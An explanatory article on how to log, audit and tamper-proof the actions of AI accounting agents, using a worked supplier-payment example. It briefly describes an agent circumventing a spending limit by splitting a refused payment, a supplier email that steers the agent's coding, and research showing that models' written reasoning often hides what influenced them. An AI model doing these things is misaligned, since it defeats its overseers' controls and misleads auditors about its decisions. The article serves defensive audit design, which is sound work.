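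The EU's AI Act regulates the logs of AI systems directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider (usually the company that developed the system) to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Other laws may require longer.

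A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or such a product itself, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers areas such as policing, education, recruitment and the credit scoring of individuals, where a bad decision could harm a person's safety or rights. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, whatever the amount, so the Act regulates an agent that does this more lightly than one that ranks job applicants.

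A finance agent can become a high-risk system under the EU AI Act if the company gives it additional tasks. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, so it could cover an agent that decides whether a sole trader may buy on credit. It also includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour. An agent that only codes travel expenses would probably fall outside the list, but one that scores employees on how suspicious their claims look might not.

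These duties don't apply yet, even to high-risk systems. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

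Six months is a short time to keep an accounting record. An auditor who examines the 2026 accounts in February 2027 may ask about an entry from January 2026, 13 months earlier. A company that kept its logs only for the Act's minimum period would have deleted the log for that entry in summer 2026. In the EU, national bookkeeping and tax laws are a better guide to how long a company must keep the carton invoice and its ledger entry.

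### The reason for a change, and the version that made it

The table applies each rule to the agent's correction on Wednesday morning.

| Rule | Binds the example company? | What it must keep | Whose identity | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Rule 3 | Only if it is an Indian company | The change and its date | Not mentioned | Eight years |
| US, section 13(b)(2) | Yes, if it is listed in the US | Accurate books in reasonable detail | Not mentioned | No period stated |
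| US, Rule 17a-4, audit-trail option | No, only broker-dealers | The change, its date and time, and enough to re-create the original | The individual, "if applicable" | Six years for a ledger |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Usually not | Events relevant to risks and to monitoring the system | Only in remote biometric identification | Six months |

None of these rules expressly requires the company to record why the agent changed the entry or which version of the agent did it. A log entry such as "account changed from equipment to packaging, Wednesday 08:15, accounts-payable agent" could satisfy even Rule 17a-4. The agent might have made that change because it reread the purchase order, because an employee rewrote its instructions for choosing accounts overnight, or because an email from the supplier contained text that altered its behaviour. The controller can ignore the first cause,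 but the last would be a security incident.

The model version matters for a similar reason. Suppose the supplier replaces the language model on a Monday, and the new version miscodes one payment in 50. The example company would then have eight wrong entries a day, or 40 by the end of the week. If each log entry carries a version number, the controller can limit the search to that week's 2,000 payments. Without it, she may have to search all 100,000 of the year's payments. Only COSO's voluntary guidance recommends recording the model version.

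These omissions were less serious when people kept the books. An auditor could ask a clerk in March why she had changed an entry in January, and she might remember or have a note. An agent usually can't recall a particular entry two months later unless the software saved the information it used. Without that record, the agent may give the auditor a plausible explanation that isn't based on what happened in January.

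US regulators have already dealt with a small part of the version problem. Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep the reports they use to look for unusual activity in customer accounts, which are somewhat like a daily digest, for 18 months. A firm may instead re-create a report when a regulator asks for it. If a change to the computer system prevents the firm from re-creating the report in its original format, the firm must supply a record explaining each change that affected the report. If the firm can't re-create the report at all, it must be able to produce the parameters behind it.

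The example company could apply the same idea to its controller's digest. If the digest flagged payments above $10,000 in March but only those above $25,000 in June, a payment of $15,000 would appear in March but not in June. The controller might then think the agent had stopped making such payments, unless someone had recorded the change of limit.

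## The Auditable Agents framework: what a log entry must contain

The laws on financial records require an agent's log to contain the change, its date and sometimes a name, and leave the rest to the company. In April 2026, Nian, Yuan and colleagues at four US universities proposed a fuller list in *Auditable Agents*. They start from the questions people ask after an agent has done something wrong (what happened, whether it broke a rule, and who was responsible) and work out which records are needed to answer them. Their running example is an agent that emails information to someone who shouldn't have it, but the method suits payments well, because a payment has a definite amount and recipient and is usually covered by a written rule.

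### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues want an auditor to be able to reach a verdict with five parts, each of which depends on one condition. The parts are the action, the circumstances, whether the action complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well protected the record is. For the carton invoice, the auditor might find that the agent paid $2,000 at 10:00 on Tuesday, on the first attempt and after a successful match; that the payment followed the payment rules; that the finance chief had delegated the authority to make it; and that nobody can alter the log without being detected.

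The first condition is action recoverability. The log must contain enough to reconstruct every action that matters, such as a tool call or an approval. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of these actions that appear in the log and the share of the necessary fields that the log keeps for them. A log with 400 lines reading "payment created, $2,000" would score 100% on the first measure. If reconstructing a payment takes ten fields and the log keeps two, it would score 20% on the second.

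The log alone can't be used to calculate the share of actions it contains, because missing actions leave no entry. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' tool calls, includes a plan to deliberately interrupt the logging software and then compare the calls that reached the other system with those in the log. The plan has no results yet. The example company could run a simpler version every day by counting payments. If the bank executed 400 payments and the log contains 398, the agent made two payments that were not logged.

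Lifecycle coverage means the log also shows the stages of a job, including retries, refusals, approvals and handovers. Suppose a spending limit refuses a $12,000 payment, and the agent then sends the same supplier two payments of $6,000. Each payment looks fine by itself, so a reader can see that the agent got around the limit only if the log includes the refused attempt. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of stages the log covers and how much it leaves out, because a log that misses one stage in ten could be missing one step or a thousand. They concede that the first measure can't distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and suggest marking the start and end of each stage.

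Policy checkability means that a program can decide from the log whether the agent followed a rule. This works only for what the paper calls structural policies, such as "payments to a new account need prior approval", and not for rules like "pay only reasonable expenses". Each check has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to decide.

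Nian and colleagues measure the share of rules that are decidable and the time between a violation and its detection. Under their formal definition, a violation is detected once the log contains enough to reveal it, even if nobody has looked. A bad payment at 10:00 could therefore have a detection delay of a few seconds, even if the controller opens the digest 23 hours later. A company that reports this delay should also report how long it took before someone read the digest.

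Responsibility attribution requires a complete chain from the software that acted back to the person who authorised the action. If the payment agent asks a second agent to match the invoice, and the second agent uses another company's document reader, the log should name all three and the employee who authorised the work.

Evidence integrity concerns whether anyone could have changed the log. Nian and colleagues use four levels, from weakest to strongest: no protection, logs that only accept additions, logs that link their entries mathematically, and digital signatures. A database table that an administrator can edit unnoticed is at the lowest level, and the database gaps that KPMG found at large Indian companies would put those companies there too. The other four conditions are worth little without this one, since a complete log may still be false.

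A company sets a minimum score for seven of the measures and calls its agent auditable if the agent meets them all. The paper gives no guidance on choosing the minimums, so a company could set them low enough for almost any log to pass. At least one minimum is easy to choose for supplier payments, because the bank statement lists every payment and the log should too.

### The log entry for a $9,400 payment

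Suppose a pallet maker sends the example company a $9,400 invoice for 470 pallets at $20 each and asks for payment to a new bank account. Most of the agent's payments need no individual approval, but rule 7 requires an employee to approve the payee, the account and the amount before the agent pays a supplier at a bank account it hasn't used for that supplier before. The agent's first "create payment" request gets no reply from the bank, so the agent tries again.

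| Field | What the entry contains | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Payment number and times | P-20931; invoice read at 13:58, payment approved at 14:31, bank accepted it at 14:33, all on Tuesday | The order of events |
| Agent and version | Accounts-payable agent, under its own login; model version 5.2; instructions version 31 | Which other payments the same version made |
| Delegated authority | Finance chief, 1 September: pay matched invoices, up to $1 million a day | Who gave the agent the power to pay |
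| Inputs | The emailed invoice; an order for 470 pallets at $20; a delivery receipt for 470; the old and new bank details | Whether the agent read the documents correctly |
| Policy version | Payment rules, version 12 | Which rules applied on Tuesday |
| Checks | Invoice, order and delivery match; the day's total would reach $612,400, under the cap; the bank account is new, so rule 7 applies | Why the agent stopped and asked |
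| Approval | Accounts-payable manager, 14:31: $9,400 to the pallet maker, account ending 4471, one payment only | Whether the agent followed rule 7 |
| Tool call and reply | "Create payment", $9,400, account ending 4471; the bank replied "accepted" | Whether the agent paid what the manager approved |
| Retries | No reply at 14:32; sent again at 14:33 with the same payment number | Whether the company paid once or twice |
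| Ledger and bank references | Journal entry 88417; bank reference 7730, on Wednesday's statement | Whether the books and the bank agree |

Real software would probably write a separate record for each event and link the records by payment number, because a blank on Tuesday's line can't be filled in on Wednesday if the log accepts only additions. The framework applies either way, since it counts the fields a reviewer can gather from all of a payment's records.

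The retry field prevents duplicate payments. If the agent had sent its second request under a new number, the bank might have treated it as a second payment and sent $18,800 in total. A log with only the successful request would show nothing unusual.

The approval has to name the payee, the account and the amount, because a bare "approved" could refer to a different amount or to the supplier's old account. It should also come from a system outside the agent, because otherwise the agent could write its own approval.

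Some published designs record much less. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a reusable audit trail for agents that is supposed to capture each action's parameters, the request that triggered it and the agent's reasoning. But the sample code for the start of an action stores only the time, the session, the action's name and a marker showing that it is about to begin. For the pallets, that would give something like "14:33, session 81, create payment, before". The sample is a short illustration, and Yu presumably expects developers to extend it. A developer who copied it unchanged would have a log that listed every payment without the request or reasoning behind it.

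### Deleting the approval field

The most useful result in *Auditable Agents* is Proposition 1. If even one field needed to decide whether an agent followed a rule is missing from every relevant record, the rule is undecidable. This follows because a rule is decidable only if the relevant records together contain every field needed.

Without the approval row in the table, the reviewer can still see that $9,400 went to a new account, that the invoice matched the order and the delivery, and that the day's total stayed under $1 million. The matching rule and the cap are therefore still decidable, and the agent complied with both. Rule 7 is undecidable because the log would look the same whether the manager approved the payment or the agent never asked her.

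Recording more of everything else wouldn't help. At ten tool calls per payment, the company logs 4,000 calls a day, or about a million a year, but none of them would show whether the agent had followed rule 7.

A missing field is different from an empty one. If the log has an approval field and the entry for the pallets reads "none", the reviewer can tell at once that the agent broke rule 7.

Nian and colleagues admit that Proposition 1 "is not a deep result". It nearly restates their definition of a decidable rule, and that definition is a little too strict. Suppose a rule requires both an approval and a daily total under the cap. A payment that breaks the cap violates the rule with or without approval, but under the definition the rule is still undecidable if the approval field is missing. A company can avoid this problem by writing the two requirements as separate rules.

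The proposition is still useful for designing a log. Before the agent makes its first payment, the company can write down its payment rules, list the fields each rule needs, and check that the software records them. If it discovers a year later that a field is missing, somebody might find the manager's email about the pallets and settle that one case, but searching mailboxes for 100,000 payments would be impractical. Signing the log then wouldn't help much either, because a signature can't show whether anyone changed the log before it was signed.

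### Who approved the model, and who keeps the record

The pallet entry names model version 5.2 but not the person who decided to use it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an audit trail that includes such decisions. It follows a language model from its training data through testing and deployment to later updates, and records people's decisions in the same log as technical events. The paper defines three kinds of decision: approvals, waivers (limited exceptions to a control) and attestations (formal statements, for instance that testing was complete). Each has an owner, a reason or statement, and a scope.

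One of their cases is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version was running, with which settings, and who had approved it. In many companies those facts are scattered across configuration files and email threads. The proposed trail would keep them in one place, but investigators would still have to interview staff and analyse logs to learn why this customer got bad advice.

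If a new model version started miscoding the example company's payments, the trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would show who approved the switch and what test results they had seen.

Waivers can also change whether a payment breaks a rule. Suppose a bank merger gives 60 suppliers new account numbers, and the finance chief suspends rule 7 for those suppliers for a week. The week's payments to them look like violations unless the log records the waiver, which lets a reviewer check that each payment went to one of the 60 suppliers during that week.

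Nian and colleagues object that this trail covers the life of a model rather than the work of an agent. They are mostly right. The core format has fields for the model, the dataset and the deployment, but a payee or an amount would have to go into a free-form "details" field, so it might not be recorded. However, Ojewale and colleagues also allow for "profiles", sets of extra required fields for a particular industry, though they don't write one for accounting. An accounting profile could require an approval record before any payment to a new bank account, which would put Proposition 1 into practice.

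Ojewale and colleagues' code shows that developers can add this kind of logging with few changes to existing software. We don't yet know whether auditors would find the logs useful, and they list this as a subject for future research.

More than one company usually shares the work of keeping the record. The firm that builds the agent has to build the logging too, because a customer can't save a field that the software never produces. The company that uses the agent has to decide which of its own rules the log must support, protect the log from the people and software it covers, and set up alerts. If agents from several suppliers share a job, whoever runs the software that passes work between them should make sure that the identifier P-20931 stays the same from the invoice to the bank. Supplier contracts should assign these duties.

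Detailed logs also create a privacy problem, because they collect bank details and correspondence in one place. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging summaries that point to fuller records kept under stricter access controls. The pallet entry does this in a small way by showing only the last four digits of the account number. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between full records and data protection law but don't resolve it.

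### Why the agent's explanation isn't proof

The pallet entry has no field for the agent's own explanation of what it did. A company could easily add one, since many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text often reads like a careful clerk's note, so a reviewer might take it as the reason for the payment.

To test whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, researchers have put a hint to a particular answer in the question, then checked whether the model used the hint and whether its reasoning mentioned it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, according to the review of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Newer models may do better or worse, but a reviewer has no reason to assume that they always disclose what influenced them.

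Suppose the pallet maker's email includes the sentence "most customers book these as equipment". The agent books the pallets as equipment and explains that they last for several years. An accountant might well accept that explanation. If the agent was actually following the email, the explanation wouldn't show her that, and the agent might follow the next supplier's suggestion just as readily.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer, when the model needs that reasoning to get the answer right. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the comparison tested only one kind of hint. On this evidence, an agent's written reasoning for a long reconciliation is probably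 a better guide to how it reached its answer than its one-line reason for choosing an account, because it could choose the account without writing out any reasoning. Even long reasoning can mislead, since models sometimes keep writing it after they have settled on an answer.

Training may be part of the cause. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out that developers reward models for giving reasons that people find good and safe, so the models get better at giving such reasons, whether or not they match what happened inside the model. If that is right, a polished explanation of a bad payment shouldn't reassure anyone.

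*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires an explanation to identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors led to the decision. A reviewer can't tell whether an explanation meets this standard just by reading it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent, describes a way to test an explanation by changing the factor that the model called decisive. If the agent said it chose equipment because the pallets last a long time, the company could give it the same documents with "reusable" changed to "single-use" and see whether it still chose equipment. The company could also remove the sentence about other customers and see whether the choice changed.

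The company can perform this test only if it kept the inputs and can still run the same model version, which is another reason to log both. Because a model's answers vary, the company would have to repeat the test several times. Even then, it would learn how the agent tends to handle such documents, not what caused its choice that Tuesday.

Ojewale and colleagues accept a similar limit for audit trails in general. A trail can show that the email arrived before the agent chose the account, but not that the email caused the choice.

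The agent's explanation is still worth saving because it may give an investigator a lead. The company should label it as the agent's own account and not use it to judge whether the payment followed rule 7. The bank's confirmation and the manager's approval come from other systems, and they establish compliance whatever the agent wrote.

### The evidence behind the framework

Nian and colleagues support their proposal with three sets of results, all from tools that members of the group developed. They disclose this and ask for independent replication.

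The first set shows how insecure agent software can be. It comes from a scan of six well-known open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, which produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever input the language model supplies. In a finance agent, the equivalent would be a "create payment" function that accepts any account number without checking it.

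The figure of 617 comes from a scanner, described in *Agent Audit* (2026), that examines an agent's code and configuration without running the agent. The scanner looks for problems such as exposed passwords, risky data flows and excessive privileges, but doesn't measure whether an agent's log is complete. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with basic security gaps are unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit. This argument is plausible but indirect. None of the six projects is an accounting product.

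A finding may also turn out to be harmless. The group scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the tool. Automatic sorting classified 615 of the 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a rival method, objects more generally that reading code can't show whether anyone could trigger a flaw in a running agent. It reports that Agent Audit found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, another agent project.

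The second set of results measures the delay added by Aegis, another of the group's tools. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls in a row, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than about 23 milliseconds. At 4,000 tool calls a day, the example company's agent would lose roughly 33 seconds.

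*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which describes a separate design, reports an even lower figure of about 174 microseconds of checks for a request with one tool call, or less than a second a day for the example company. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Aegis time includes a round trip to another program and a scan of the call's contents. The ATI figure also comes from one laptop, without a test under heavy load. But both are tiny next to the seconds a language model often takes to respond, so delay is not a good reason to go without a log.

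False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked test set, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the example company's agent would trigger 48 false alarms a day. If an employee took three minutes to clear each one, clearing them all would take almost two and a half hours. The harmless calls in the test included database queries and file reads, and a company might get fewer false alarms after adjusting the rules to its own payments. It should measure its false alarm rate before buying such a tool.

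The third set deals with missing logs. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell which of several agents wrote each part of a text. A language model chooses one word or piece of a word at a time, and the method uses a secret key for each agent to bias those choices slightly. The bias is too small to spoil the text, but an auditor with the keys can detect the pattern and find where one agent stopped and another began.

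In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with every agent's name removed from the conversation records, it identified the responsible agent only 21% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods.

The method would help little with the pallet payment. It works only if every agent used its key when it wrote the text, so a company has to set it up before it loses its logs. Even then, it might show which agent drafted a query to the pallet maker, but not whether the manager approved $9,400, because analysis can't recover a field that left no trace.

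Nobody has yet shown the whole framework working on one real system. Nian and colleagues haven't taken a deployed agent, measured all five conditions and reached a verdict on a known violation, and they studied no commercial products. Their results show that good logging is technically practical. The case for the five conditions rests on argument, which is fairly strong for payments because it is hard to see which one an auditor could do without.

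### Blocking a payment or explaining it later

Nian and colleagues argue that a company that blocks bad payments still needs a record, because it has to be able to explain why it blocked one payment and allowed another, and show who overrode a block. They add that the software that checks a tool call before it runs is also in the best position to log it, so a company that blocks payments this way gets much of its audit trail as a by-product.

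This reply shows that a company needs both, but not that both are equally valuable. GAO's preference for preventive controls still makes sense, and a company with a limited budget should probably enforce rule 7 before perfecting its records of it.

But a forged request can pass every check. Suppose a thief sent the email about the pallet maker's new bank account, and the manager believed it. The agent and the manager both followed their rules, so nothing blocked the payment. The company would learn of the theft when the real pallet maker asked for its money. With the full log entry, the company could give the bank the account and payment reference within minutes, find the email that started the fraud, and search for other payments to the same account.

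## Tamper-evident logs: how a changed record is detected

Suppose the agent broke rule 7 by making the $9,400 payment to the pallet maker at 14:33 on Tuesday without approval. On Thursday, a database administrator who wants to hide the mistake adds an approval to the log and dates it 14:31 on Tuesday. The ledger still agrees with the bank statement because the amount and the account haven't changed. An auditor who reads the log in February sees a payment that appears to have followed the rules.

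A tamper-evident log would let the auditor detect the added approval, though it wouldn't stop the administrator from adding it. Nian and colleagues call this protection evidence integrity. Most of the methods behind it are decades old. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines them in a prototype for AI agents and tests what each part adds.

### Hashes and chains

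A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. SHA-256, the version in Agent Flight Recorder, turns anything from one word to a year's ledger into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 code, so a matching code is very strong evidence that the data haven't changed.

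In a hash chain, the program calculates each record's code from the record and the previous record's code. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write this as Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is the new record, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, ‖ means "joined to" and H is the hash function.

A toy hash shows the effect with numbers small enough for a calculator. For each payment, it multiplies the previous payment's code by 31, adds the new payment in dollars, divides the total by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new code. For the first payment, it uses 0 as the previous code.

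| Payment | Amount in the log | Code in the log | Amount after tampering | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cartons | $2,000 | 6 | $2,000 | 6 |
| 2. Pallets | $9,400 | 613 | $4,900 | 101 |
| 3. Labels | $1,800 | 863 | $1,800 | 943 |

If someone changes the second payment to $4,900, its code should be 101, but the log still has 613. The person can replace 613 with 101, but then the third record's code should be 943, and the log still has 863. A real hash would cover every field, so adding an approval late would break the chain in the same way.

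The toy hash is too weak for real use because a payment of $10,397 in second place would also give 613. SHA-256 makes such substitutions impractical, but it can't stop the administrator from recalculating every later code. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds to record an event, so rebuilding a day's chain of 4,096 entries would take roughly a fifth of a second.

The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else holds one of the later codes. If the controller wrote down 863 on Tuesday evening, the administrator would have to produce a changed log that still ended in 863, which he couldn't do with SHA-256. A code that someone keeps outside the system for this purpose is called an anchor.

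### Signatures and stolen keys

A digital signature connects a hash with whoever holds a particular key. The signer uses a secret private key to calculate the signature from the hash, and an auditor checks it with the matching public key, which anyone may have. If the agent's server signs the last hash of each day, the administrator can't replace that hash without the private key.

But whoever runs the server that stores the key may well have access to it. The auditor also has to know whose key it is. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes another logging design for AI, takes this lesson from Sigstore, a software-signing service.

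Cryptographers began working on the problem of stolen keys in the 1990s. Their goal was that an intruder who takes over a machine at 14:00 and finds its current key should still be unable to change the entries from 13:00 without detection. *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, by Ma and Tsudik, credits Bellare and Yee, who published a report on the subject in 1997, with first defining this goal.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to detect changed log entries by using a new key for each entry. The machine authenticates an entry with a secret key, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old one. A hash can't be run backwards, so an intruder who finds the key at 14:00 can't use it to get the key from 13:00. A second, trusted machine holds the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check the whole log.

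Ma and Tsudik point out that, with this method, an intruder can delete the latest entries that the trusted machine hasn't yet received, and the remaining entries still pass the check. An intruder would most want to remove those latest entries because they cover the minutes just before the break-in.

### Proving one entry out of 4,096

The example company's agent makes 4,000 tool calls a day, and approvals and refusals bring the day's log to 4,096 entries. To check one entry against the last code in a chain, an auditor needs every entry in between.

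A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes all 4,096 entries, joins the resulting codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2,048 codes. It repeats the pairing and hashing, halving the number of codes each round, until one code, called the root, is left after 12 rounds.

To prove that the pallet payment belongs to Tuesday's log, the company gives the auditor the entry and 12 hashes. The first is the hash of the adjacent entry, the second covers the neighbouring pair, the third covers the neighbouring four, and so on up to the last, which covers the other half of the log. The auditor hashes the pallet entry, combines the result with each of the 12 in turn, and compares the final hash with the root the company handed over on Tuesday night. If anyone has since added an approval, the two won't match. The 12 hashes take 384 bytes, and the auditor doesn't have to read any of the other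 4,095 entries.

The saving grows with the log, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their version of the tree can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged. The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system protects billions of certificates.

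Crosby and Wallach also suggest a use that would suit a finance department. Each branch of the tree can store the amount of the largest payment beneath it. If an auditor asks for all payments above $10,000, the company can prove that it left none out, because a branch marked $9,400 can't contain one. The proof covers only logged payments, and it relies on the logged amounts being correct.

### What Agent Flight Recorder stores and publishes

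Agent Flight Recorder intercepts an agent's tool calls and saves eight kinds of information about each call. The pallet entry already includes most of this information, such as the rules the payment was checked against, the manager's approval, the software versions and the bank's reply. The recorder also saves hashes of the documents the agent used, records the payment the model proposed separately from the command that ran, and names any other agent that asked for the payment.

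Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it.

They advise that, in real use, the approval field should carry a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. The administrator could still type the manager's name into the log, but he couldn't produce her signature for $9,400 to the account ending 4471 without her key.

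For each event, the recorder creates a small fixed-size record that holds a hash of the event's contents and a few details, such as the time and the name of the tool. It keeps the contents separate from this record, and can encrypt them and store them elsewhere. The hash chain links the small records, and in most of the tests each group of 100 records formed a Merkle tree.

The program then hashes each tree's root together with the previous batch's result. In the paper's notation, this is Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where Mₜ is the root of the new tree. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's recorded result no longer matches the one recomputed from the remaining batches.

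Finally, the recorder publishes the 32-byte code Rₜ on a public blockchain. Many computers keep this shared record, so no single company can rewrite it. The administrator could rebuild every chain and tree inside the company, but the published code would still match only the original log.

At 4,096 entries in an eight-hour day, a batch of 100 takes about 12 minutes to fill. The administrator could change an entry during those minutes, and the recorder would then publish a code for the false version. Smaller batches shorten this window, but the recorder has to publish more codes.

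### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 artificial events. Without hashes, their checker detected none of the changes. With a hash chain, it detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the change to the last entry in both cases because no later entry was linked to it. Adding Merkle trees allowed the checker to detect all ten edits and all ten deletions.

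These results overstate the protection a company would get from a chain or tree alone. A change to the test log's last entry went undetected because no later code depended on it. This means the simulated tamperer did not recalculate the later codes after changing an entry, whereas a competent administrator hiding a change would.

The test of forks is closer to that case. In a fork, the company keeps two versions of the log, each with a valid chain, and might show one to its auditor and the other to a tax inspector. The chain and the trees detected none of the ten forks, but the checker caught them all once it could compare them with the published codes. This is the most useful result in the paper, although it could have been predicted from the design.

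Publishing is cheap on the right network. It costs an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The example company logs about a million events a year, so it would pay about $23 a year on the low-cost network or $69,000 on Ethereum. If it published one code per working day, it would pay only about $1,700 a year even on Ethereum. These estimates assume prices that can change quickly.

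The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one simulated attack, a text search of a plain log for the relevant rule check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the recorder's rule field returned only the correct one. A well-organised database without hashes would probably have done about as well.

None of the test events was a real payment. The researchers measured the recorder's speed on 38 events from a coding agent, but the tampering and search tests used artificial data and questions they wrote themselves. They also didn't compare the recorder with a log that has no blockchain, such as one whose codes an outside service signs and dates, so the tests can't show that a company needs the blockchain.

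### False entries and missing entries

A published code lets people detect later changes to the log, but not entries that were false when they were recorded. If the agent misread 450 cartons as 500, or if a thief sent the email with the pallet maker's new account number, the log will contain the wrong number and still match the code. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey described a similar limit, writing that no security measure can protect entries made after an attacker has taken control of the machine.

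Hashes can't reveal an action that nobody logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. If someone uses the agent's login to pay a supplier through the bank's website, the payment never passes through the recorder, and the chain still looks intact. They suggest making the recorder harder to bypass by running it on hardware that can prove which software is running, but they haven't built this. A simpler check that is already possible is to compare the number of payments on the bank statement with the number in the log.

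The company also has to preserve the log's contents, because nobody can reconstruct an invoice from a 32-byte code. If the company loses them, the published code proves little more than that a log existed.

### Does a finance team need a public ledger?

Internal audits probably don't need a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that hash chains with write-once storage are enough for them. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who haven't agreed in advance on anyone to trust.

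Write-once storage accepts new records but prevents old ones from being changed or erased, usually until a set period ends. It can protect a record from tampering, which a hash can't do. Schneier and Kelsey explain that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes write-once media or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

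A company that uses write-once storage has to trust whoever runs it. Crosby and Wallach object in their conference slides that the security of such products depends on their operating correctly. If the administrator who edited the approval also manages the storage, he might be able to switch off the lock or send the agent's entries elsewhere. The company should therefore have the storage managed by a person or outside firm with no access to the agent or the ledger, for the same reason that it separates payment duties.

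Schneier and Kelsey designed their changing keys for machines that could contact a trusted computer only occasionally. They write that a machine with a fast, reliable connection can instead send each entry to the trusted computer as it creates it. The example company's agent needs a connection to the bank to do its job, so it can also reach a second server.

The company could reasonably copy every log entry to the separate storage within seconds and email the day's Merkle root to its outside auditor each night. The auditor's mailbox would then be the anchor. A timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time, would serve the same purpose more formally. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the records of AI agents' work with such a timestamp, signatures, and a Merkle log.

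Reconciliation with the bank would find unlogged payments and altered amounts, but not an approval added later. The separate copy would reveal that change, because the pallet entry has no approval in Tuesday's copy but has one in Thursday's version.

Crosby and Wallach argue that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, and they suggest that accounting firms could regularly check their clients' log servers. A company could check a few random entries every night with very little effort.

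A public ledger could help in a dispute with another company. Suppose the pallet maker also uses an agent, the two companies disagree over whether the order was for 470 pallets or 940, and neither trusts the other's log. Codes published on the ledger would show that each log existed before the dispute began, though not which one was right. But companies that trade regularly have a contract, and they could name a timestamping authority in it instead. The fee for a public ledger is small, but it would be a larger burden to manage another set of keys and explain the system to an auditor who might have accepted the separate copy anyway.

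### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

A permanent log can conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets people have their personal data deleted in some circumstances. The pallet maker might be a sole trader whose name and bank details are personal data. An employee might attach a medical receipt to a travel claim by mistake.

The right to deletion doesn't apply while another law requires the company to keep the data. The company could therefore refuse to delete the pallet invoice in its second year, but probably not the medical receipt. Once the legal period for the invoice ends, the company needs another reason to keep it. With write-once storage, unlike a public blockchain, the company can set the lock to expire when the legal period does. It can also keep attachments out of that storage until someone has checked them.

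The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, advises organisations as a general rule not to store personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. It adopted its final guidelines on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, little changed from the 2025 draft, and the board won't accept the nature of the technology as an excuse for breaking the law.

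Publishing only a hash doesn't always keep the data secret. If a bank account number has eight digits, an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possibilities within minutes and see which one matches. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the final guidelines generally treat a plain hash as insufficient protection. The company can join a long random number, called a salt, to the data before hashing and store the salt separately. Someone who doesn't have the salt then has no practical way to guess the account number.

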